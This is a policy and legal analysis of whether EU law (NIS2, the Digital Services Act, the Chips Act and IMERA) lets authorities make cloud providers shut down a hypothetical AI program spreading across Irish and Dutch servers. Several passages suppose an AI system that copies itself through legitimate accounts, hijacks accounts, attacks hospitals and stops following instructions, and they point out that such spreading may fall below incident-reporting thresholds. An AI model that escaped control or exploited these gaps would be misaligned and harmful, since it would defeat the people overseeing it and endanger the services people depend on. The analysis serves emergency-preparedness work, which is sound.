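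Luxembourg matters most for the test case. The Commission sent it a formal notice in 2024, and it was among the eight states without a law in August 2025. But the Commission did not take it to court in July 2026, which suggests that Luxembourg had notified the Commission of its law by then. That notification would show only that Luxembourg considers its law complete. The law may still lack some of the powers that NIS2 requires the authority to have.

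The Court of Justice held in *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987) that national authorities may not rely on a directive against a private party if it has not been transposed into national law. An Irish official therefore could not cite Article 32 to order a data-centre operator to cut the power. Financial penalties put pressure on the government, but they give the official no powers in the meantime. Ireland may still have some powers under the rules it made for the EU's previous network-security directive, which covered cloud services under a lighter regime and did not list data-centre services.

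In the test case, the Irish gap is manageable as long as the provider obeys Luxembourg. It would be much more serious if the provider took its cybersecurity decisions in Dublin. Ireland would then have jurisdiction instead of Luxembourg, but no NIS2 power to give an order. The Dutch minister could act against the provider only at the Irish authority's request, which would be hard to obtain because parliament has not yet designated that authority. No NIS2 order to the cloud provider could then reach the program in any of the three countries, even though the program and servers would be the same as before.

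### When the provider has to report

The provider's 24-hour early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the provider suspects malicious acts and whether the incident could affect other countries. After the 72-hour notification, the provider must give updates on request and send a final report within a month, or a progress report if the incident is ongoing. It reports to the national computer security incident response team or, in some states, the competent authority, which should reply within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. If both sides use all the time available, the provider may not get a reply until two days after it noticed the problem.

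The duty applies only to significant incidents. For cloud and data-centre providers, the Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 defines these with numerical thresholds, among other criteria. A cloud incident is significant if:

- a service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes;
- availability is limited for over an hour for more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than 1 million of them, whichever number is smaller; or
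- a suspected malicious act has compromised the integrity, confidentiality or authenticity of data connected with the service.

A data-centre provider has a significant incident if its service is completely unavailable for any length of time, or if availability is limited for more than an hour. Compromised data after a suspected malicious act and compromised physical access to the building also count. Some general criteria apply to both cloud and data-centre providers, such as a financial loss above €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

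An AI system that hijacks one customer's account could meet the criterion on malicious acts without causing any outage. A system that copies itself through legitimate accounts might meet none of the criteria, for the same reasons it might not count as an incident. The provider would then have no duty to report what may be the more dangerous case, though it could do so voluntarily. Article 30 lets any organisation, including an AI developer outside the scope of NIS2, report significant incidents, threats and near misses without taking on additional obligations. An ordered shutdown of a whole region might itself cross the availability thresholds.

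### Response teams and crisis networks

If the incident concerns two or more states, the national authorities must inform the other affected states and ENISA without undue delay. The matter can then go to several bodies in turn, each with more technical and political influence than the last but hardly any power over companies.

The response teams monitor threats, issue warnings and help companies deal with incidents. They may scan a provider's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses without being asked, but the scan must not disrupt the service. Their one notable power to give orders is in Article 23(7), which allows a team, after consulting a company, to require it to inform the public about a significant incident. A state may set up its response team inside the competent authority. The same organisation could then both advise and instruct a provider, but the instruction would still have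 to be based on the authority's enforcement powers.

The national teams also form a network, and ENISA provides its secretariat. At a member's request, the network can discuss a coordinated response to an incident and, where possible, implement it. In the test case, the Irish team could pass on technical signs of the program to help its Dutch counterpart find more copies. Each team would still need the provider's cooperation to stop the copies.

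Under NIS2, an incident is large-scale if it exceeds one state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two states. The test case could easily qualify. National cyber crisis authorities work together on such incidents through EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network. The Commission is a full member when a large-scale incident is likely to have a significant effect on services that NIS2 covers, and an observer otherwise. The network assesses the consequences, proposes measures, coordinates crisis management and supports political decisions, but it cannot order a state or a company to adopt its proposals.

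The national representatives in EU-CyCLONe may not have the power to give orders at home. Under the law published in Staatsblad, the Minister of Justice and Security is the Dutch cyber crisis authority, but the Minister of Economic Affairs has the enforcement powers over cloud and data-centre providers. If EU-CyCLONe agreed that the Amsterdam region should close, the Dutch representative would have to take the proposal to another ministry, which would still need a request from Luxembourg.

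Three other instruments would support the response. The EU's 2025 cyber crisis blueprint describes how national and EU bodies should work together in a crisis, but it is a Council recommendation and is not binding. The Cyber Solidarity Act created a reserve of private incident-response firms that states can call on. Luxembourg could use it to get more specialists, but they would need the provider's consent or an authority's order to work on the provider's machines. The Council's integrated political crisis response arrangements help member states and EU institutions share information and coordinate decisions, but add no power to command a cloud provider.

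### What the 2026 proposal would change

According to the European Commission, the January proposal to amend NIS2 would clarify the rules on jurisdiction and give ENISA a new role in supporting the supervision of companies that operate in several countries, including by facilitating mutual assistance. If ENISA already knew whom to call in each country and what a valid request had to contain, Luxembourg might get Dutch help in hours rather than days. The explanatory memorandum describes this role as support for the member states, so a national authority would still issue the order.

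Under a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, companies would report incidents through a single entry point that ENISA would develop and maintain. A provider dealing with a fast-moving program would then spend less time filing similar reports under different laws. Depending on who could see the reports, officials might also notice sooner that incidents in different countries had the same cause.

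The amendments to NIS2 would again need transposition, and the Dutch law came into force 22 months after the original deadline.

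## Does the Digital Services Act reach cloud services in a crisis?

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, is a regulation, so it needs no transposition into national law. Its crisis mechanism, in Article 36, covers only very large online platforms and search engines, and a cloud provider as such is neither. Article 51(3) does cover cloud hosting. It lets a court temporarily restrict users' access to a service, but only after a procedure that takes weeks at least, and a program could keep running while access is restricted.

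### Cloud providers as hosts

The DSA classifies intermediaries by what they do with other people's information. Some only transmit it or store it briefly to speed up transmission. Hosting services store it at a customer's request, and the recitals in the adopted text, published by the Council of the EU, list cloud computing as an example. An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates the stored information to the public at the customer's request, as social networks and online marketplaces do.

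Article 36 is among the stricter rules for Commission-designated platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Recital 13, most cloud services fall outside this group, however large they are. A cloud service that acts as infrastructure for a website or an app does not count as disseminating what the users of that website or app post. A cloud service is also not a platform if public sharing is only a minor, ancillary feature. A storage service that people used mainly to publish files might be a platform, but a company that rents out processors is very unlikely to be one.

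Some of the biggest cloud companies also own designated services, such as Amazon's online shop (a very large platform) and Google's search engine (a very large search engine). Under recital 15, however, each rule applies only to the services within its scope, so the Commission could not use Amazon's shop to reach Amazon's data centres.

A colocation operator may fall outside the DSA because its customers store information on their own machines. Classification depends on what each service technically does, so an operator that also managed storage for its customers could be a host.

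### The steps in Article 36

Under Article 36, a crisis exists when extraordinary circumstances lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Recital DSA 91* gives examples including armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics. It does not mention AI, but the examples do not rule it out. A program that was disabling hospitals in several countries would probably meet the definition. One that was only copying itself might not, unless officials could show what it threatened.

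The procedure then has five steps.

1. The European Board for Digital Services recommends action. The Board is made up of the Digital Services Coordinators, the national authorities responsible for supervising intermediaries. Each state has one vote and a simple majority is enough, according to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach*.
2. The Commission decides whether to follow the recommendation. It must take "utmost account" of it but does not have to act. Whatever it requires must be strictly necessary, justified and proportionate.
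3. The Commission's decision can require a provider to do one or more of three things: assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, apply effective and proportionate measures to prevent or limit that contribution, and report back.
4. The provider chooses the measures and applies them within a reasonable period set in the decision.
5. The Commission monitors the results and reports to the Board at least monthly. If it considers the measures ineffective or disproportionate, it can consult the Board and then require the provider to review them.

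The actions can last up to three months. On the Board's recommendation, the Commission can extend them by up to three more months or end them early. The article does not make clear whether the Commission can extend them more than once.

Because the provider chooses the measures, the Commission cannot use Article 36 to order a suspension, even against the companies it covers. The Commission might try to get the same result indirectly. The measures must be effective, and in some emergencies only switching off a feature would work. If the provider chose something weaker, the Commission could treat that as a breach of Article 36. Breaches can lead to an order to comply, a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover and daily penalties for delay. Before a final decision, however, the provider must have at least 14 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings. Article 70 allows quicker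 interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage to the service's users and, at first sight, an infringement.

The provider would reply that Article 36(5) leaves the choice of measures to it, even after a review, and that the Commission cannot remove that choice by calling its own preferred measure the only effective one. This reply is strong whenever more than one measure could plausibly work. The DSA Observatory finds it hard to predict what would follow a review, but suggests that the Commission may want to nudge companies towards other measures rather than impose them.

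### ChatGPT and other AI services

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Article 36 is in the same section of the DSA as those duties, so in early December 2026 the Commission could not yet use it against ChatGPT.

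It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), but ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching the web. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes the designation to cover only the part that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine are less certain, noting that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34.

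That argument is weaker under Article 36, which refers to the functioning and use of a provider's services but does not mention related systems. The Commission would have to show that the chat function was part of the designated service, or that search itself was contributing to the crisis.

The Digital Services Act also covers AI features built into other designated services. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how the social network X had handled the risks of adding the AI tool Grok. In a crisis, the Commission could presumably require X to assess Grok's contribution to the crisis and choose measures to limit it.

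Suppose that in 2027 attackers were using ChatGPT's search function to find vulnerable hospital systems during a wave of cyberattacks. The Commission could require OpenAI to examine this misuse, act on it and report back. OpenAI might block certain searches, limit automated use or temporarily turn off web search, but the Commission could not dictate which. The decision would not bind the cloud companies whose machines run ChatGPT. It probably would not cover businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models either, because they use a different service from the one the Commission designated.

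### The negotiations of spring 2022

Lawmakers designed Article 36 to counter disinformation. The Commission proposed it to the member states on 22 March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when DSA negotiations were already well advanced. According to Bertuzzi's *DSA* (2022), the Commission argued that the draft law relied too much on measures that were voluntary or planned in advance by platforms. A platform could meet all its yearly duties and still be unprepared for an extraordinary event. The immediate concern was pro-Russian information manipulation, and the Council had recently banned two Russian state broadcasters.

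The proposal alarmed civil-society groups, 38 of which signed a joint statement in April. The draft, then numbered Article 27a, would have let the Commission declare a crisis by itself, under a vague definition and with no time limit. The groups feared that the Commission could restrict access to information for years unless a court stopped it. *Civil Society To EU*, a statement from Access Now, one of the digital-rights organisations involved, called for a clearer definition, a time limit and public scrutiny of the Commission's talks with platforms.

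The final text meets some of these demands. The Commission needs the Board's recommendation, its measures have a time limit, and it must publish its decision. It must also report to Parliament and the Council every year after adopting such decisions, and again three months after the crisis ends.

The definition is still broad. As the DSA Observatory points out, the law does not explain how to tell when a threat is serious, and the recital includes emerging conflicts. The Commission's discussions with a provider can also remain private, because the Commission has to publish only its decision.

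Both sides were arguing about what people would be able to see and share online. Most of the measures that Article 36 borrows from Article 35 likewise concern content moderation, recommendation systems, advertising and the design of online services. The Commission would have needed quite different powers to control computing capacity, starting with some authority over the companies that supply it.

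### Voluntary crisis protocols

Article 48 provides for crisis protocols, which companies agree in advance. The Board can recommend that the Commission start work on one, and the Commission then encourages very large platforms and search engines to take part, along with smaller ones where appropriate. A protocol should set out what triggers it, what each participant will do, how long the measures will last and how the public will learn about them afterwards. The measures can include displaying official information prominently, naming an emergency contact and assigning more staff to reports of illegal content.

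Participation is voluntary, and the Commission can ask for changes to a protocol but cannot impose them. If a very large platform joins, however, independent auditors check each year whether it has kept its commitments. The DSA Observatory notes that breaking these commitments could eventually lead to penalties if the Commission concludes that the platform has failed to mitigate its risks.

In November 2025 the Commission announced it was preparing a DSA incidents and crisis protocol. Pingen says the protocol is meant to help authorities coordinate when information manipulation is large-scale or cross-border. It was still being prepared a year later, when the European Board for Digital Services (2026) discussed it on 19 November. A list of emergency contacts at the big platforms could be useful if an AI system were spreading through them, but a protocol with this purpose would not obviously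 involve cloud providers.

### Has the Commission used Article 36?

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 36 by late 2026. It must publish any decision under that article, so its use would be much easier to detect than a confidential instruction under NIS2. Pingen's chronology of DSA developments from November 2025 to February 2026 includes investigations, requests for information and a fine, but no crisis decision.

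The Commission faced something close to an Article 36 crisis in October 2023, when it described an unprecedented increase in illegal and harmful content online after the Hamas attack on Israel. Some platforms were already subject to the DSA's stricter rules, but the Board did not yet exist and so could not recommend a crisis decision.

*Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425* (2023) encouraged member states to coordinate through an informal network and meet regularly about incidents. It also referred to the EU Crisis Protocol, a voluntary arrangement from 2019 under which police and online services respond together to terrorist content. Neither was binding on platforms. The recommendation was due to expire on 17 February 2024, when the Digital Services Act became fully applicable.

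### The power to restrict access

Article 51 gives Digital Services Coordinators powers over all intermediaries within their state's competence, including cloud hosts. For a provider established in the EU, the competent state is normally the one where it has its main establishment. Under the DSA's recitals, this is the head office or registered office from which the provider exercises its main financial functions and operational control, whereas under NIS2 it depends on where the company takes its cybersecurity decisions. A cloud provider could therefore answer to Luxembourg under NIS2 and to Ireland under the DSA.

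Restricting access under Article 51(3) is a last resort. The coordinator must first have used all its other powers under Article 51, such as orders and fines, to end an infringement. The infringement must still be causing serious harm that no other power under EU or national law could prevent. The coordinator then requires the company's management to draw up and carry out an action plan.

If management does not do enough and the serious harm continues, the coordinator can ask a court to restrict access temporarily, but only if the infringement also involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. Before going to court, it must normally give interested parties at least two weeks to comment. The provider and others with a legitimate interest can also take part in the court proceedings, so a hospital that relied on the service could be heard before it lost access.

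The restriction lasts for four weeks. The court can allow the coordinator to extend it by four weeks at a time, up to a maximum number of extensions. The coordinator can grant each extension only if the provider still has not taken the necessary measures and the restriction does not unduly limit access to lawful information.

Under Article 82, the Commission can ask a coordinator to use this procedure, but only against a very large platform or search engine. The Commission must have exhausted its own enforcement powers and must give interested parties at least 14 working days to comment. Exhausting those powers could take a long time. Pingen reports that the Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the DSA in December 2025, fining X €120 million two years after opening the case.

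| | Article 36 | Article 51(3) | Article 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Very large platforms and search engines | All intermediaries, including cloud hosts | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Trigger | A crisis | A continuing infringement, serious harm and a crime threatening life or safety | The Commission has exhausted its powers; the Article 51(3) conditions then apply |
| Who decides | The Commission, after the Board's recommendation | A national court, at the coordinator's request | A national court, after the Commission asks the coordinator to act |
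| Possible result | An assessment, measures of the provider's choice and reports | Restricted access for users | Restricted access for users |
| Minimum time for comments | None | Two weeks | 14 working days |
| Duration | Up to three months, with an extension of up to three more | Four weeks, renewable | Four weeks, renewable |

Pingen's chronology lists no Commission request under Article 82. It deals mainly with EU institutions, so it is weak evidence of whether any national court has restricted a service under Article 51(3).

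A cloud provider could avoid the procedure by complying with the DSA, which does not require hosts to prevent customers from running dangerous software. The most relevant duty, in Article 18, requires a host to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A provider that knew a program was attacking a hospital and did not report it could therefore be in breach. But it could end the breach by reporting the attack, and the coordinator would then lose its grounds for restricting access, even if the program was still running.

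The coordinator can also act faster under Article 51(2), which lets it adopt interim measures, or ask a court to do so, to avoid a risk of serious harm. It does not have to exhaust its other powers first. The article does not list the permitted measures, so in principle they might include disabling a customer's account. But the coordinator can use this power only where its tasks under the DSA require it, so it would have to connect the measure to at least a suspected infringement by the provider. If the provider had done nothing wrong, a court would probably find no such connection.

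National authorities can also order hosts to remove illegal content or disable access to it. The DSA sets some conditions for these orders but, according to recital 31, does not provide the legal basis for them. An authority would need to find that basis in another EU or national law.

### Why a program could keep running

When a court blocks access to a website, visitors see an error page but the server keeps running. Blocking access may be enough if the harm comes from people seeing the content. But a program that copies itself does not need visitors, and it can still attack other networks or rent servers from another company unless someone also blocks its outgoing connections.

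The users of a cloud service are its tenants. If a court interpreted a restriction on their access narrowly, tenants could no longer log in to their accounts, but their machines would keep running. This could make an emergency worse. If a developer's model had stopped following instructions, the restriction would lock out the developer, who is best placed to shut it down.

On a broader interpretation, access to a computing service means being able to use its computers, so a restriction would require the provider to stop the tenant's machines and would work like a suspension order. The wording gives this interpretation some support, because the court must restrict access to the service itself where technically feasible, and can restrict access to the online interface only where it is not.

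The rest of the provision fits the narrow interpretation better. Its safeguards for users concern access to lawful information, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking of websites and apps. The provision also mentions the addressee of the measure separately from the provider, so a court could presumably direct an order at an internet access company, which can block traffic but cannot stop a machine in somebody else's data centre.

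In the test case of the program spreading through Ireland and the Netherlands, the Commission could not use Article 36 against the cloud provider, but it might be able to use it against other companies. For example, if the program tricked people on a very large social network into revealing their passwords, and this contributed to a serious threat, the Commission could require the network to choose measures against it. Those measures could slow the hijacking of new accounts but would not stop the copies already running.

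Article 51(3) would not help either as long as the provider cooperated, because there would be no infringement to start the procedure. If the provider refused to meet its DSA duties, the coordinator would have to try its other powers, wait for an action plan to fail and allow two weeks for comments before it could go to court. A binding instruction under NIS2 would be faster for the hijacked accounts.

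The Commission is reviewing which services the DSA should cover. On 4 December 2026 it invited comments for an evaluation of the law, and it aims to complete that evaluation by November 2027, according to its publication *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. Extending Article 36 to cloud providers would require amending the law.

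## Could the Chips Act's crisis powers ration computing?

The European Union adopted the Chips Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, in September 2023 after the chip shortages of the pandemic. During a declared crisis, the Commission can order a chip factory to make chips for a customer that urgently needs them. In one respect this goes further than the DSA, which leaves companies to choose their own measures. The Chips Act contains no power to stop a computer or to decide who may use one. At most, it could affect how many new chips reach a data centre some months later.

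### What counts as a chip crisis

Under Article 23, a semiconductor crisis exists only if two conditions are met together:

- Serious disruptions in the supply chain, or serious obstacles to trade in chips within the EU, are causing significant shortages of chips or of the materials and intermediate products needed to make them.
- The shortages prevent the supply, repair or maintenance of essential products used by critical sectors, to an extent that seriously harms how those sectors function.

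The Chips Act does not define terms such as "serious disruptions" and "significant shortages", which leaves the Commission a lot of room for interpretation, according to Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026). The law firm's example of a case that might qualify is a war, blockade or natural disaster that cripples the maker of about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

However broadly the Commission interprets these terms, it needs a shortage, and a program running out of control on rented servers does not directly cause one. The program could cause one indirectly by disabling several chip factories. If hospitals then could no longer get their scanners repaired, both conditions might be met. The Commission could help the hospitals get chips, but it would gain no power over the program.

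When the Commission learns of a risk of serious disruption, it must call an extraordinary meeting of the European Semiconductor Board without undue delay. Every member state has a vote on the Board. The Commission then assesses whether the two conditions for activating the crisis stage are met. If it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that they are, it can propose activation to the Council, which decides by qualified majority through an implementing act. The Chips Act sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment or the Council's vote. Each activation can last up to 12 months, and the Council can prolong it more than once.

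### The three tools

Once the Council has activated the crisis stage, the Commission can request information, issue priority-rated orders and buy chips on behalf of member states.

Under Article 25, the Commission can ask companies in the semiconductor supply chain about their production capabilities, capacity and current disruptions. The supply chain covers chip production from raw materials and design to packaging. The Commission can fine a company up to €300,000 (€50,000 if it is small or medium-sized) for giving wrong information or missing the deadline, intentionally or through gross negligence. A cloud provider that only buys chips is outside this supply chain, although one that designs its own might be inside it. Even then, the Commission could use the answers only for the purposes of the Chips Act, not to track down a dangerous program.

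A priority-rated order under Article 26 requires a factory to accept an order for crisis-relevant products and put it ahead of other work. It can bind three groups:

- "integrated production facilities" and "open EU foundries", which are innovative plants that have applied for and received one of these statuses from the Commission;
- other chip companies that agreed to the possibility when they received public support;
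- any chip company established in the EU that has received a similar order from a foreign government, if the foreign order significantly affects critical sectors.

The order is a last resort. The Commission must first consult the Board and hear from the company that runs the factory, and the price must be fair. The Commission cannot issue the order if the company is unable to make the product or would suffer an unreasonable economic burden. A valid order overrides the company's existing contracts, and customers cannot claim damages for deliveries it delays. If the company fails to comply, intentionally or through gross negligence, the Commission can impose a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day (0.5% for smaller companies). For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, that is about €410,000 a day. Before imposing any penalty, the Commission must give the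 company at least 14 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

Under Article 27, if two or more member states ask, the Commission can buy chips for all the states that want to take part. Those states then decide how to use the chips. This common purchasing does not bind any company and carries no penalty.

All three tools concern goods. The Act defines crisis-relevant products as chips, intermediate products and materials, which excludes server time. The Commission could not even use a priority-rated order to make a cloud provider reserve machines for a hospital. The EU's law on market emergencies, IMERA, allows priority requests for a wider range of products, but companies can refuse them.

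### Data centres as beneficiaries

The Act lists 13 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure, energy, health and defence. Apart from defence and security, the list comes from a directive on the resilience of critical organisations, adopted on the same day as NIS2. NIS2's digital infrastructure sector includes cloud and data-centre providers, so the Chips Act's probably does too.

A data-centre operator would probably benefit from priority-rated orders through its suppliers. These orders can help "users of semiconductors" from critical sectors or companies that supply those sectors. The Act defines users as companies that make products containing chips, and an ordinary data-centre operator makes none. The direct beneficiary would therefore be the manufacturer of its servers, though a cloud company that builds its own servers might qualify itself. Either beneficiary must have taken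 appropriate precautions against the shortage and still been unable to avoid it.

For example, a shortage of power-control chips might delay the servers for a cloud region that hospitals rely on. The Commission could then require a chip factory to fill the server manufacturer's order before a toy company's. That would give the cloud region more computing capacity, whereas an official trying to contain an AI system would want to reduce it.

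### Would diverting chips slow AI down?

One can still reasonably argue that these powers could ration computing. Article 24 requires the Commission to restrict priority-rated orders and common purchasing to the critical sectors that the shortage disrupts or threatens to disrupt. In some crises, these might include health and defence but not digital infrastructure. Factories would then fill medical and military orders first, and AI developers would wait longer. Since the most ambitious developers keep buying new hardware, a year of delays could hold back the training of larger models.

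The legal part of this argument is sound, but the Commission controls very little of the relevant supply. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, including AI chips, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) places all of the EU's leading-edge manufacturing capacity at one Intel plant in Leixlip, Ireland. Taiwan produces more than 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Commission cannot send a priority-rated order to a factory there.

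The EU could use these powers to divert simpler chips, such as power electronics and microcontrollers, which Europe does make and AI servers also need. That might delay some servers, but many server makers are outside Europe and could look for other suppliers.

The Commission would also need a genuine shortage to justify its orders. If it used them mainly to hold back AI, a company whose own order was pushed back could ask the EU courts to annul the decision as a misuse of powers.

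Halting all chip deliveries would not stop servers that are already running. They need electricity, cooling and a network connection, and a priority-rated order affects none of these. A lack of spare parts would reduce a data centre's capacity only gradually, as components failed. In the test case, the program is copying itself across servers that the cloud provider installed long ago, so every copy in Ireland and the Netherlands could keep running even if no new chip reached Europe for a year.

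The powers are therefore better suited to limiting growth than to handling an emergency, though they would be a poor way to do either. A government worried about the pace of AI development would do better to restrict large purchases of AI chips directly, but the Chips Act provides no power to do that.

### The Nexperia dispute

The EU's crisis mechanism was still unfinished when a real shortage occurred. In 2025, the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending and policy, found that the mechanism was "not yet ready for deployment", according to *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026). At the time of the audit, six companies were still going through the approval procedures that would make priority-rated orders possible.

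On 30 September 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs used the Goods Availability Act, a national emergency law, to intervene at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. The order, announced on 12 October, allowed the minister to block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia's future in Europe or the supply of its chips, while normal production could continue. *When the chips are down*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the government took ownership of Nexperia. That overstates the order, which did not transfer the company's shares to the government.

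China responded by restricting exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package a large share of the company's chips. The chips were mostly cheap and simple, but carmakers could not easily replace them, and those in Europe and the United States warned that production was at risk. The Commission's impact assessment records effects on the car industry in several member states. The Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November.

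The Council does not appear to have activated the crisis stage. Activation would have been hard to miss, because it requires a vote by the member states' ministers and obliges the Commission to report to Parliament at least every three months. The impact assessment also uses the case to argue for stronger preparation, and criticises the Commission's lack of a binding way to get information from companies when the crisis stage is not active.

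The case might not have met the definition anyway. The first condition was probably satisfied, since a serious disruption had left carmakers short of chips. The second is more doubtful, because transport is on the list of critical sectors but car manufacturing is not. The Commission would have had to show that a lack of new cars or spare parts was seriously harming transport itself. Activation might also have achieved little. The missing chips were in China, and the Commission could have ordered replacements only from the few European factories subject to its orders, if any of them could make the same components.

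Nexperia is a useful precedent for a government taking emergency control of decisions at a technology company. The Dutch minister acted alone under national law, without a Commission proposal or a Council vote. But the minister did not order any factory to stop, and the law was meant to keep goods available. The case also shows that the harm from an intervention can spread, so a state that suspended a foreign-owned cloud provider would have to consider retaliation against companies that had nothing to do with the emergency.

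### What Chips Act 2.0 would change

The Commission cited Nexperia when it proposed a replacement for the Act, known as Chips Act 2.0, on 3 June 2026. Articles 39 to 43 of the proposal would keep the definition of a crisis, the Council's role and the three tools. The maximum fines and penalties would also stay the same. The proposal would mainly change whom the Commission could address.

| | Chips Act in force | Proposed Chips Act 2.0 |
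|---|---|---|
| Information before a crisis | Voluntary | Compulsory for companies that receive a request after an alert |
| Information during a crisis | Companies in the supply chain | All companies in the supply chain |
| Priority-rated orders | Integrated production facilities and open EU foundries | European semiconductor technology initiatives and strategic projects |
| Common purchasing | Open to willing member states | Open to willing member states |
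| Length of each activation | Up to 12 months, renewable | Up to 12 months, renewable |
| Fine over an information request | Up to €300,000 | Up to €300,000, including for requests before a crisis |
| Penalty for ignoring a priority-rated order | Up to 1.5% of daily turnover per working day | Up to 1.5% of daily turnover per working day |

European semiconductor technology initiatives would include makers of equipment and materials, packaging companies and some chip designers, as long as they brought something new to the EU. Strategic projects would be major cross-border ventures that reduce the EU's dependence on others. As under the current Act, the Commission could also send priority-rated orders to companies that had agreed to accept them in return for public support, or that were subject to a foreign order. A company would not fall into any of these groups just by running a data centre.

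The penalty clause appears to contain a drafting error. Article 51(4) links the daily penalty to Article 43, on common purchasing, when it should refer to Article 42, on priority-rated orders. Unless lawmakers correct the error, a factory could use it to contest a penalty.

Two other provisions might affect compute providers. Article 38 would let the Commission send compulsory information requests before a crisis to companies in the semiconductor "value chain". That term is broader than "supply chain", and the current Act defines it as running from a product's conception to its end use. If the new law kept that definition, a company that operates thousands of AI chips could arguably receive a request. But the Commission could send requests only to assess the risk of a supply disruption, not to find out what was running on the chips.

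Article 32 would let the Commission classify a critical sector as "risk-prone" if there was evidence of supply-chain risks. If the sector did not follow the recommended precautions, the Commission could require it to take specific measures, such as stockpiling chips or buying from more than one supplier. These requirements could apply to data-centre operators, and would not depend on a declared crisis. Their purpose would be to keep operators running through a shortage.

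The argument about slowing AI could become somewhat stronger in the 2030s. The Commission wants a strategic project to build an EU plant for AI and other advanced chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. As a strategic project, the plant could receive priority-rated orders, so the Commission could move some AI developers down the queue in a shortage. It would still have no control over the chips those developers had already installed.

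Chips Act 2.0 was still a proposal on 28 October 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) described it as legislation in progress. The Service's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) reports that the proposal went to Parliament's industry committee. Freshfields expects the wider range of addressees to be among the proposal's more contested parts. The Commission plans to publish a blueprint for managing chip crises by mid-2027, drawing on an exercise it ran with member states in 2025.

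## Would an internal market emergency help or hinder a shutdown?

The European Parliament and Council's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (IMERA, 2024) covers most goods and services, including cloud computing. It gives the Commission no power to stop a service, but it could reduce the harm from a shutdown by helping to find replacement capacity for hospitals and other tenants. It could also hinder a shutdown, because once the Council has declared an emergency and listed cloud computing as a service needed to deal with it, IMERA may prohibit a member state from closing a cloud region.

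### A law to keep borders open

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, member states banned exports to one another and restricted travel, which worsened shortages of protective equipment. IMERA is meant to keep goods, services and people moving in the next crisis. *Internal Market Emergency* (Moberg, 2025) describes the law as treating the market as the main victim of an emergency and the people living in it as secondary victims. An official who wants to shut down a dangerous program would instead be trying to protect people by stopping a service.

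IMERA defines a crisis as an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event of extraordinary nature and scale, natural or man-made. The event must at least potentially have a severe negative impact on the internal market, and it must disrupt free movement or supply chains. Recital 7 mentions large-scale cyberattacks alongside forest fires and earthquakes, so an attack by an AI system could qualify.

The Council can declare emergency mode only if the disruption is severe and there is concrete and reliable evidence of an obstacle to the free movement of goods, services or people that affects at least one vital sector. In the test case, the program creates no such obstacle as long as it only copies itself and other customers' services keep working. If it disabled the booking systems of the ports of Dublin and Rotterdam, goods would get stuck and the conditions might be met.

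The shutdown itself could also create the emergency. Moberg gives the example of the 2010 eruption of an Icelandic volcano. The ash was dangerous to aircraft, but the decision to ground them, rather than the ash itself, would probably have justified emergency mode. If several governments closed cloud regions to contain a program, and businesses across Europe could no longer serve customers in other countries, the closures could be the main obstacle to free movement.

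Cloud and data-centre services are not on IMERA's list of exclusions. The list covers medicines, medical devices, semiconductors, energy products, electricity, financial services and defence products, although some of IMERA's free-movement rules still apply to the medical items. Semiconductors have their own crisis rules in the Chips Act. Because electricity is excluded, the Commission could not use IMERA to ration a data centre's power supply. In September, the EU was considering separate powers over electricity, according to Euronews' *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis* (2026).

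### How the Council declares an emergency

The law has three modes. The default is contingency mode, in which the Commission and the member states watch for early warnings and run exercises, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*. Vigilance mode is for a threat that could become an emergency within six months. National authorities then monitor the supply of critical goods and services, but companies can decline to give them information. The third is emergency mode, which the Council can activate without going through vigilance mode first.

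A declaration usually starts with a national liaison office alerting the Commission and the other states to a significant incident. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, which has one member from each state and a Commission chair, gives its opinion. If the Commission considers there is an emergency, it proposes emergency mode to the Council, which decides by implementing act. Moberg concludes that a qualified majority is enough, meaning at least 15 of the 27 states with at least 65% of the EU's population. A government that expects to close a cloud region could therefore be outvoted.

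Each declaration lasts six months at most, and the Council can extend it by up to six months at a time. IMERA sets no deadline for the Board's opinion, the Commission's proposal or the Council's vote.

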